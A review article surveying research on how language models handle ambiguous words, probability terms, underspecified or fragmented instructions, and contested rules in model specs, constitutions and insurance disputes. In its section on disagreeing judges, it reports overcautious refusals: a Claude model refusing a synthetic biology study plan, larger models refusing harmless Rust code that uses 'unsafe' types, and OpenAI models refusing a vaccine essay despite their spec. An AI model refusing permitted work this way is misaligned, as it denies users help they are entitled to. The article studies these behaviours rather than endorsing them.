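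Ellinger and colleagues then added one sentence to the request: "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning." Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete answers rose by 51 points on the five-year-old version and by 39 on the simple-language version. The reminder helped less with the plain request, where GPT-4o mini's share fell by 17 points. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 116 pairs of replies to prefer complete answers. On words outside the training set, its share rose by 26 points for simple language and 14 for a five-year-old.

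### A sentence from earlier in the conversation

A word's recent use can influence which sense a person thinks of next, an effect psychologists call word-meaning priming. Cai and colleagues adapted a 2013 experiment by Rodd and colleagues to test for it in Vicuna and an early-2023 version of ChatGPT. They first gave the model 44 sentences, such as "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm." They then gave it ambiguous words such as "post", one at a time, and asked for an associated word for each. A reply such as "work" showed that the model had taken "post" to mean a job rather than mail.

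After reading a sentence that used an ambiguous word in one sense, ChatGPT gave a word associated with that sense 53% of the time, compared with 33% without the sentence. Vicuna's rates were 32% and 15%. When the sentence said "job" instead of "post", the rates were 38% for ChatGPT and 19% for Vicuna, neither significantly higher than with no sentence. The topic of employment alone was therefore not enough, and the effect depended mainly on having seen the word itself.

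This carry-over is often useful in ordinary conversation. A user who has been discussing a post at an accountancy firm probably still means the job when the word comes up again. But in the experiment, nothing connected the later word to the earlier sentence, so the shift had no such justification. Because the models saw each ambiguous word alone, the result also doesn't show that priming would override a clear sentence such as "Has the post arrived?" The experiment measured only the models' replies, not whether earlier text changes a word's internal representation.

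Earlier text did not always have an effect. In "The hunter shot the dangerous poacher with the rifle", either man could have the rifle. People are more likely to think the poacher has it if an earlier sentence mentions two poachers, because "with the rifle" then helps identify which one was shot. Neither model's interpretation changed in this way. No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026.

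### Probability words

Researchers can measure how a model interprets vague words such as "likely" and "possible" by asking it for a number. The broadest recent test, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), covers 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, repeating each one ten times. The study compared these answers with human estimates from Mosteller and Youtz's summary of 20 earlier studies.

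The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. But some people put "possible" near zero and others put it near 50. The models' average is close to the second group's answers, so the 14-point gap doesn't show that the models use a meaning no human shares.

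People also don't treat opposites as mirror images. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to 96. Petridis and colleagues point out that if a model tells a patient that side effects are unlikely, the patient may infer a lower risk than the model's number for the word. They suspected that the models' numbers were inflated more for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence was weak (a difference of about 2 points).

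They also tested whether each model used words consistently. A model received a number, chose a word for it, and later converted that word back into a number without seeing the original. On average, GPT-5.5 was 4.5 points away from the original number and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 points away. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, and four small models did worse than that. Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers steadier, but it increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors, such as GPT-OSS 20B sometimes ignoring the word and estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

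This test used single words without context, one wording of the instructions, and human data collected well before language models existed. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), experiments have shown that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare, and also when its consequences are severe. A model that gave "likely" the same probability in every context would therefore be more consistent than its users, but it would sometimes misunderstand them.

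Models react to context, but not always in the right way. Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Belem and colleagues, in which models judged how confident a speaker was from the wording of a statement. The models gave the same expression a higher number when they treated the statement as true than when they didn't. People did this too, but much less. Whether a model treats the statement as true shouldn't affect its answer, because the question is about the speaker's confidence.

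The main evidence on differences between languages comes from an older study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), which placed 17 expressions in short contexts and compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 expressions, and its median for "likely" differed from theirs by 15 points. Changing the subject of the sentence from "he" to "she" made no significant difference. Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English changed GPT-4's median by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 for "we doubt".

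A shift of 40 points may reflect a loose Chinese translation of "we doubt" rather than a difference in how the model understood the phrase. The study also had no separate group of Chinese speakers for comparison, so it can't show which of the model's two readings was closer to what its users meant. An article in Fortune (2026) by one of the researchers presents the results as a finding about today's chatbots, but developers have since replaced the tested models several times.

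The number a model gives for "likely" may not match how often it is right when it uses the word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled average human values for 115 expressions and used them to score the uncertainty words in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K's school maths problems, where the scores did worse than chance, so reading its hedges in the ordinary way would have misled a user.

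## Experiments on incomplete and ambiguous instructions

Suppose a developer prompts a travel assistant to give personalised recommendations in a friendly, casual tone, avoid handling bookings, and clarify ambiguous preferences. A user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. The prompt is underspecified if the developer also wants the assistant to remind the user about visas but didn't say so, assuming that any travel adviser would.

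In these experiments, nobody has written down the missing requirement, so the model has to guess it or ask, whereas a system reading Wu and Xiao's contracts could look up the missing definition elsewhere in the document.

### Requirements left out of a prompt

The travel prompt comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, who measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Some came from developers' published prompts. GPT-4o generated others by listing likely failures and examining smaller models' mistakes. The researchers then kept only the requirements that at least one of three people considered important.

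Each prompt stated only ten of a task's 20 requirements, with the selection rotated so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model. A script or a judging model checked every answer against all 20 requirements, and the judging model's verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, at least 98% of the answers still met the omitted requirement. This happened much more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for conditional ones (22.9%), which apply only in some situations. For example, a summary at the top suits almost any answer, and developers have probably trained models to provide one. A visa reminder matters only for international travel,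 so a model has to notice when a request calls for one.

Whether a model met an omitted requirement also depended on what else the prompt said. The rate at which models met an omitted requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice that for a stated one. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9 points for omitted requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. Adding a line about restaurants to a prompt that doesn't mention visas could therefore change how often the assistant mentions them.

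Updating the model can have the same effect even when the prompt stays the same, so the variation is arbitrary from the developer's point of view. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left the rates steady or improved them, but 5.9% of omitted requirements got worse by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

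Some of these omissions might not bother a real developer, since one vote out of three was enough to put a requirement on the list. The prompts were also artificial, and the study didn't involve any developers at work.

### Why stating everything also fails

Adding every missing requirement to a prompt does not ensure that a model will meet them all. When a prompt stated a single requirement, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama met 79.7%. Some requirements conflict, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other formatting rules. But rates also fell where there was no obvious conflict. Llama's rate for mentioning transport options fell by 63.9 points, which Yang, Shi and colleagues attribute to models' limited ability to follow many instructions together.

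Crowding cost GPT-4o about 14 points per requirement, which is less than the 22.6 points that omission cost on average across the three models. These results are therefore not an argument for short prompts in general. They suggest leaving out what the model does anyway, such as the summary at the top, and stating what it tends to miss, such as the visa reminder. Developers seem to find this choice difficult. Of the requirements taken from real prompts, models met 65.2% without being told to. The right choice may also change with the next update. (Software can help to make it, as the evidence on remedies shows.)

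### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often leave something out at first and supply it later. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recover when this happens by splitting complete instructions from existing tests into short messages. One instruction asked for a database query to find stores that have more products than the average store. In the split version, the user first asks for "large stores", and only later messages explain that size means the number of products and that a store is large if it has more than the average.

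The experiment tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The six tasks were solving maths problems and writing code, database queries, software commands, summaries and table captions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. If the model asked a question, the simulated user could reply with the relevant piece. The model could attempt an answer at every turn and was scored on its best one.

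Splitting the instruction lowered scores by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0. The new wording accounts for little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces in one message.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to separate lost ability from unreliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by about 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 70 and 83 with the full instruction, but about 20 and 71 with the split one.

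The small loss of aptitude shows that models could still do most of the tasks sometimes, but a user who has the conversation only once can't count on a good run. On four of the six tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has the same aptitude as one that succeeds in all ten.

Models often proposed a complete answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer. In one variation, the simulated user ended by saying that the earlier answers were wrong and repeating all the information in a single list. Scores improved but stayed below those for a single complete message with the same information. So an early guess about "large" can still affect the answer after the user has defined the word.

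The instructions were split into unusually small pieces, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same trouble with 31 instructions that the researchers split into only two pieces each. Unreliability stayed at about 30 points even when the researchers made the models' output as predictable as possible. Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and think models would do worse in real conversations, which are messier. That is plausible but untested. All the tasks were in English and had answers that could be scored against a standard.

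### When "it" could mean two things

In the travel and database examples, the writer left out information, but a pronoun can be unclear even when the sentence seems complete. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) gave five models short passages about several things, followed by a question such as "Why can it fly?" If the passage mentions a helicopter and a drum, common sense is enough to tell that "it" means the helicopter. If the passage also mentions an owl, "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl.

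The researchers accepted three kinds of response to an unclear question: asking what the user meant, hedging while naming at least one candidate, or answering for both candidates. When only one candidate made sense, every model gave an acceptable response more than 90% of the time. With two candidates, GPT-4o did so 81% of the time in English, while GPT-4o-mini stayed below 13% in all five languages tested.

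Across models and languages, 78% of responses to the unclear questions either committed to one candidate or covered several without noting any uncertainty. The share rose to 97% when the user asked for simple language. This resembles the earlier finding that simplified definitions of words like "bat" drop the less common sense, because in both cases a request about style also changed how the model handled meaning.

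Ellinger and Groh then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,388 pairs of better and worse responses, all about things that can fly. On unclear questions about other properties, such as being sweet or made of wood, the model's share of acceptable responses rose from 13.46% to 96.45%. When the prompts asked for simple language, the share rose from 13.83% to 91.59%.

Most of the gain came from clarifying questions and hedging. After training, 60% of the model's responses to the ordinary requests were clarifying questions, 36% were hedged and 4% were plain answers. The scoring counts every clarifying question as correct, so a model that always asked would score 100% on these items. The comparison used only questions with two candidates, so it doesn't show whether the trained model would also ask about the helicopter and the drum, where a question would just annoy the user.

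### When an inference should be withdrawn

Listeners often infer more than a speaker literally says. If someone asks for a stack of three red blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside it, most people would make the yellow stack three blocks high. Philosophers call this kind of inference cancellable, because the speaker can withdraw it ("actually, make it two") without contradicting the original words. A good listener should also stop making the inference with a speaker who repeatedly means something else.

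In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this with two simulated speakers. Pia left out a colour or a number only when the listener could infer it from the previous structure. Lisa left out just as much, but inferring from the previous structure gave the right answer for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gave eight complete instructions. After every attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

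In one version of the experiment, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In another, they earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 points to ask a question. The table shows how much confidence fell on average on Lisa's incomplete instructions compared with Pia's, then the results of the version with questions.

| Model | Fall in confidence with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
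|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1's confidence differed most between speakers, but it asked almost no questions. Gemini and Claude asked many questions, but they asked Pia, whose omissions were safe, about as many as they asked Lisa. When instructions were complete, all three models built more than 95% of the structures correctly, and their confidence didn't depend on the speaker. The models had apparently learned that the problem was what Lisa left out, but they didn't use this to decide when to ask questions.

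Acting on an inference that is right with probability p earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking earns 5, so asking is better when p is below 0.75. The best strategy is to act on the inference for Pia (p = 1) and ask Lisa when her instructions are incomplete (p = 1/3). This would earn 340 points over the 40 instructions if the listener knew the speakers from the start. Asking about every incomplete instruction would earn 280, and always following the inference without asking would earn 240. The published accuracies and question counts imply about 184 points for GPT-5.1, 166 for Gemini and 225 for Claude, all below the 240 from always following the inference.

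People were more sensitive to the speaker in a related experiment. The 40 participants who asked at least one question did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, although nobody answered them. However, half of the participants never asked anything, and asking took only the effort of typing. The instructions were also far more uniform than ordinary speech, so the experiment can't show how well models adapt to a real colleague.

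### Recovering the task a user has in mind

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), a shopper tells an assistant "I need something to keep him busy", which leaves out nearly everything about the product he or she wants, a toy excavator for a child aged three or over. A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made without seeing the whole situation. Here, the intended task is fixed but hidden, and the assistant sees only the conversation. It has to work out the task and decide when to stop asking questions and begin.

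Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, talked to a simulated user for up to 15 turns. After each turn, in a separate conversation, the researchers had the model rank 15 candidate tasks, including the intended one. A model succeeded if it ranked the intended task first when it chose to begin. A random guess would succeed 6.7% of the time.

With the vaguest requests, models succeeded on average 22.0% of the time in shopping, 27.6% in professional work and 32.2% in coding. Qwen3.5-35B did best in shopping, at 53.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in professional work, at 40.0%, and coding, at 61.2%. In shopping, GPT-5.4 usually began within about two turns and picked the intended product only 12.9% of the time. Longer conversations weren't enough on their own, since the small Qwen3.5-9B took more than six turns and succeeded 15.8% of the time.

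The paper's abstract compares the models' 22–32% success rates with a human rate of 48%, but the figures come from different tests. In the human test, fifty people played the assistant in shopping conversations about five products, and the users made more concrete requests than in the models' test. On the same items, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. People clearly did better than the median model but may not have done better than GLM-5.1, because the standard errors were 7.1 points for people and 6.0 for GLM-5.1.

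A follow-up test helps explain why the human assistants did better. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the transcripts of the human assistants' conversations, the median model's success rate rose from 25% to 49.5%. The models could therefore work out the product from a good conversation but were worse at getting the information they needed from the user.

A language model played the user in most of these conversations, and the scores changed when the researchers altered how this simulated user worked. Results were similar when real people played the user (40.9% success, against 42.0% with the simulation), but those people already knew what they wanted. The models being tested also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might have done better in ordinary use.

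### Two older tests

Older research is mixed on how well models handle ambiguity. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) introduced AmbiBench, in which a model has to work out the rule behind some labels. If "The duck is in the canyon" is labeled X, then X might mark sentences about animals or sentences set outdoors. An explicit instruction or more examples show which rule applies.

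With up to 20 examples, text-davinci-002, OpenAI's best model at the time, beat the human participants but fell short of an ideal learner. Success seemed to require both size and training with human feedback, since smaller models with that training and large models without it did much worse.

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked models to spell out each reading of an ambiguous sentence. For example, "John and Anna are married" may or may not mean that they are married to each other. People judged GPT-4's rewrites correct for 32% of a sample of 50 examples, compared with 90% for rewrites by linguists. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence could mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

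AmbiBench tested whether models could find the one intended rule from evidence, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether they could keep several readings open. It is unclear how current models would score on either test. The newer experiments suggest a similar contrast, since GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 readily filled in Pia's missing words but did badly at handling the uncertainty about Lisa's.

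### Whether more capable models guess better

More capable models are better at guessing some of what an instruction leaves out. In the test of unstated requirements, o3-mini guessed about a fifth more requirements than Llama 3.3 70B. Dai and colleagues found that larger models in the same family ranked the intended task higher. Differences in ability to do the work accounted for 43% of the variation between models in this ranking for professional work, and 50% for coding.

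But another 39% of the variation in both settings was consistent and unrelated to that ability. In shopping, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when the request was complete, but they differed almost threefold in how highly they ranked the user's intended product when the request was vague. Laban and colleagues found that when instructions arrived in pieces, the strongest models lost about as large a share of their score as the weaker ones, and the two reasoning models did no better. The reasoning models wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

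This limit is to be expected because, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, a model may be able to carry out every reading of a request and still not know which one the user wants. A more capable model can learn what is obvious to most people, such as the need for a visa, but it can't deduce that a particular traveller has already been to Beijing and doesn't want to go back. Greater capability helps with such facts only if it leads the model to ask, and GPT-5.1 shows that a model can detect a problem and still not ask.

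There is less evidence on whether greater capability makes wrong guesses more convincing. Liu and colleagues suggested, only as a hypothesis, that larger models might fit common readings too closely and miss rarer ones. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the smallest Qwen3.5 model was confident and wrong in 4.8% of coding conversations and 7.4% of professional work conversations, compared with 17.9% and 16.8% for the largest. The largest was also confident and right more often than any other model whose confidence they measured, so part of the increase reflects greater confidence overall. GPT-5.4 did not show the same pattern.

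Those figures describe the model's confidence, and none of these experiments measured whether users found a better model's mistakes harder to spot. Omissions seem likely to be harder to spot, because a polished itinerary gives a traveller less reason to wonder what is missing. A developer could test this by giving travellers itineraries from a weaker and a stronger model, all without the visa reminder, and comparing how many notice the omission.

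## Disagreement over contested terms and written rules

If a developer tells a travel assistant to "never give harmful advice", two careful readers could still disagree about whether a tip on hitchhiking breaks the rule. This problem differs from leaving out a requirement, such as forgetting to mention visas. To find ambiguous wording, researchers ask a panel of models or people to judge the same cases. If the panel disagrees, the wording may have more than one reading.

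Measuring disagreement among a panel of judges doesn't require an answer key, which helps with words like "harmful" that have no agreed answers. But judges can also disagree because one misunderstood the case, or because they interpreted the rule the same way but weighed the consequences differently.

The disagreement affects training as well as grading. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises replies to fit a list of principles, and a judging model then picks the better of two replies according to one of those principles. Developers train the final model on these picks, and therefore on whatever reading of "harmful" the judging model applied.

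### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. They asked five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B) whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, more than half of the conversations had at least one dissenting model. For two rules, more than 85% did. One required a reply to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

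Even a clear rule can often produce one dissenter out of five. If each model independently misjudged 13% of cases under a perfectly clear rule, at least one of the five would dissent about half the time, since 1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50. To reach 85%, each model would have to misjudge about a third of cases, so careless judging is a less likely explanation for the two worst rules.

The way He and colleagues adapted the rules may explain some of the splits between judges. Anthropic wrote the principles for choosing between two replies, for example by picking the one that better supports freedom and equality. The researchers turned each principle into a requirement on a single reply. A correct answer about spreadsheet formulas neither recognises nor denies anyone's right to equality, so one judge could pass it for doing nothing wrong and another could fail it for not meeting the requirement. If the judges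 had compared two such answers, the principle would not have favoured either one.

He and colleagues also tested whether models read rules broadly or narrowly. Each model judged the same cases with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule broadly, and with an instruction to read it narrowly. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, and did so overwhelmingly for the rule on minimising existential risks to humanity. Most leaned towards narrow readings of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism, and of one against offending non-Western traditions. Because a model's leaning varies by rule, a developer can't correct for it with one general adjustment.

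A second panel was one model, Qwen2.5 32B, given 12 different instructions on how to interpret rules. The five rules that caused the most disagreement in this panel were about cruelty, privacy, freedom of thought and two kinds of threat to humanity. None of them was among the five that most divided the panel of different models. Two lists of five picked at random from 56 rules would also have nothing in common about 60% of the time. The comparison is crude, but it gives no sign that the same fault in the wording divided both panels.

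### Ambiguous rules and contradictory rules

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and had models write requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user about to face the company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%, with no caveats.

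Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Claude 4 Opus wrote a 0-to-6 scale for each request and used it to score how far every answer favoured or opposed each value. Disagreement was the standard deviation of these scores across models. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on over 70,000. Because the requests were designed to be hard, these counts don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use.

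To connect disagreement with wording, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and an answer was flagged if a majority of them found it non-compliant or unclear. Each column of the table covers 1,000 requests.

| Answers flagged | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
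|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| One to four | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The middle row is expected, because the more the answers differ, the likelier it is that at least one of them is bad. The last row is more informative, because if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may not permit any answer. All five answers broke the rules nearly five times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as they did for random requests. In a further sample, the rate rose from 0.7% of requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% of those with the most. Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as a 5- to 13-fold increase.

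Those multiples describe a rare event, since at least one answer passed more than 90% of the time even in the group with the most disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a good way for drafters to choose which requests to read first, but most of those requests will not reveal a rule that is impossible to follow.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish contradictory rules from ambiguous ones by reading the requests, the answers and the judges' reasons. They give examples of each but don't report how many they found. Rules contradict each other when every possible answer breaks some principle. Under the Model Spec, for example, models should assume that users have good intentions but also restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, the model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

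In one example of ambiguity, a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stresses fairness and another stresses the market, and either could be considered reasonable under a principle that requires an objective point of view. Defining "objective" might settle that case, but no definition would help with the researcher's request, because OpenAI would have to decide which principle takes priority.

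Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that a search for disagreement alone would have missed, because the models agreed. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Yet the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits, and in one of its examples the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. The researchers conclude that the principles on accuracy and on presenting any viewpoint conflict here.

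They tested the Model Spec of 11 April 2025. OpenAI published further versions later that year, and Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution with a much longer document in January 2026. Neither set of results therefore applies to the current texts.

### When the judges disagree

The three judges often disagreed about the same answer. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. On average, two judges agreed on 72% of answers. If each had flagged 40% of answers at random, they would still have agreed on 52%. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

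In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude rejected it because leaving out established theories sacrificed accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the principles. Here the judges disagreed about whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate, which the drafters could settle by adding a sentence to the principles.

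Other disagreements had little to do with the wording of a specification. Claude 4 Opus, for example, refused to give a study plan for synthetic biology, and Zhang and colleagues trace many of its differences from Claude 4 Sonnet on biology to a separate safety filter. When a user asked for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is the name of an ordinary feature, some larger models refused while smaller ones helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra safety training made the larger models refuse too broadly. These models reacted to a word that is harmless in Rust as if it signaled danger, and a clearer definition of "harmful" would not necessarily have prevented that.

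The models' priorities also differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. Only the OpenAI models were meant to follow the Model Spec, so disagreement among all 12 models is weak evidence about its wording.

### What annotators decide

People also interpret rules when they label training data. An annotator usually sees two replies and picks the better one, often with little instruction. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the freedom this gives annotators "alignment discretion" and measures it in two public datasets of human choices, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University.

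GPT-4o judged which reply in each pair better fitted each of 21 principles, or whether neither did. The principles may all favour the same reply, they may conflict, or none may favour either. If a user has a headache, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "See a doctor" better fits a principle of referring people to experts. Both principles are easy to understand, but the annotator still has to choose between them. Such conflicts occurred in 15–20% of pairs.

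When the principles agreed on which reply was better, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong because the principles came from a later project and the annotators were not trying to apply them. Anthropic had largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was harmful. The figures also depend on GPT-4o's reading of each principle. GPT-4o's choices went against the resulting consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when a model is compared with its own judgments, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so 9.3% and 6.9% of the time in the two datasets, respectively.

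Buyl and colleagues then ranked the principles by which tended to prevail when they conflicted, much as chess ratings rank players. They measured the difference between two rankings as the share of pairs of principles placed in opposite orders, so two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50%. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o's ranking differed from the annotators' by 35.1% and DeepSeek-V3's by 52.8%. On the Peking University data, the differences were 25.1% and 16.1%.

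The human rankings also depended on what annotators were asked. In the Peking University data, people chose which reply was better overall and, separately, which was safer. The rankings implied by these two sets of choices differed by 32.1%, about as much as the overall human ranking differed from GPT-4o's. This is not an inconsistency, because the two questions are different, but it means there is no single human ranking for a model to copy.

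*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats every choice annotators make between competing principles as interpretation. If they repeatedly favour helpfulness over another principle, they give helpfulness a higher priority that users cannot discover by reading the published principles.

### Ordinary words in insurance contracts

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal term, and a few have consulted chatbots, as Kevin Newsom did about the word "landscaping". Surveys can measure ordinary understanding, so comparing models' answers with survey results is a more direct test than comparing models with each other.

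Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, used 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged, about 30 per dispute. They asked 15 models whether each policyholder was covered, using nine versions of the question without changing the facts or the contract. Some versions put "no" before "yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, some added "not", and some offered two lettered options.

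Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine versions of the question. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, changing the statement it was asked to agree with from "covered" to "not covered" shifted the share of verdicts for the policyholder by 46 percentage points. Someone who wanted a particular verdict could therefore rephrase the question until the model gave it.

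Requiring nine identical verdicts is strict, because one version asks whether the model disagrees that the person is not covered, which many people would find confusing too. When the researchers left out the four versions that most often produced a minority verdict, a third of the verdicts were unanimous. GPT-4 was also much steadier than the total suggests, giving the same verdict in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 disputes. Three models were perfectly stable but useless on the plain yes-or-no question, because they gave the same verdict on every dispute.

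Only two models came reasonably close to human judgments. With the best version of the question, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought each policyholder was covered, and Llama 3.3 70B's accounted for 52%. With a cut-off chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

One of GPT-4's worst errors involved an artist who filled her bath with paint, which leaked and damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of people did. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bath is an internal source. The harder problem for her claim is that paint isn't water. GPT-4 may have misunderstood the contract or concentrated on the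 phrase that the researchers pointed out.

Most of the models were old or small, and the researchers chose them to test whether learning from huge amounts of text is enough. They describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in the question, but its judgments still did not correlate well with human ones. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, likewise report that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but sometimes give implausible verdicts. They suggest using models to generate arguments on both sides for a judge to evaluate.

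Others interpret similar numbers more favourably. Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real American cases, and concluded that models can follow the public's consensus at least as well as courts do. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), using data from an experiment by Choi, found that the answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer, about as far as a typical person's answer (21 to 23 points).

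By that measure, asking a model is about as good as asking one randomly chosen person. But a judge looking for ordinary meaning wants the average answer, and a small survey would estimate that much more accurately. The error of an average falls roughly with the square root of the number of people surveyed, so nine people would be off by about 7 points and 100 people by about 2. Asking nine models would help much less if they make the same errors, and *Generative Gap Filling* found that models disagree with each other less than people do.

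### "Toxic" and "hate speech"

The speaker's identity matters more for these labels than for "landscaping". A slur that is insulting when an outsider uses it can be friendly between members of the targeted group who have reclaimed it. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ+ slurs. Gender-queer annotators had judged how harmful each text would be from different speakers. The models did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from a member of the targeted group, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

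African American English raises a similar problem, which helps explain why toxicity filters remove so much of it from training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was in, so some of the original labels were probably misreadings that this information would have prevented.

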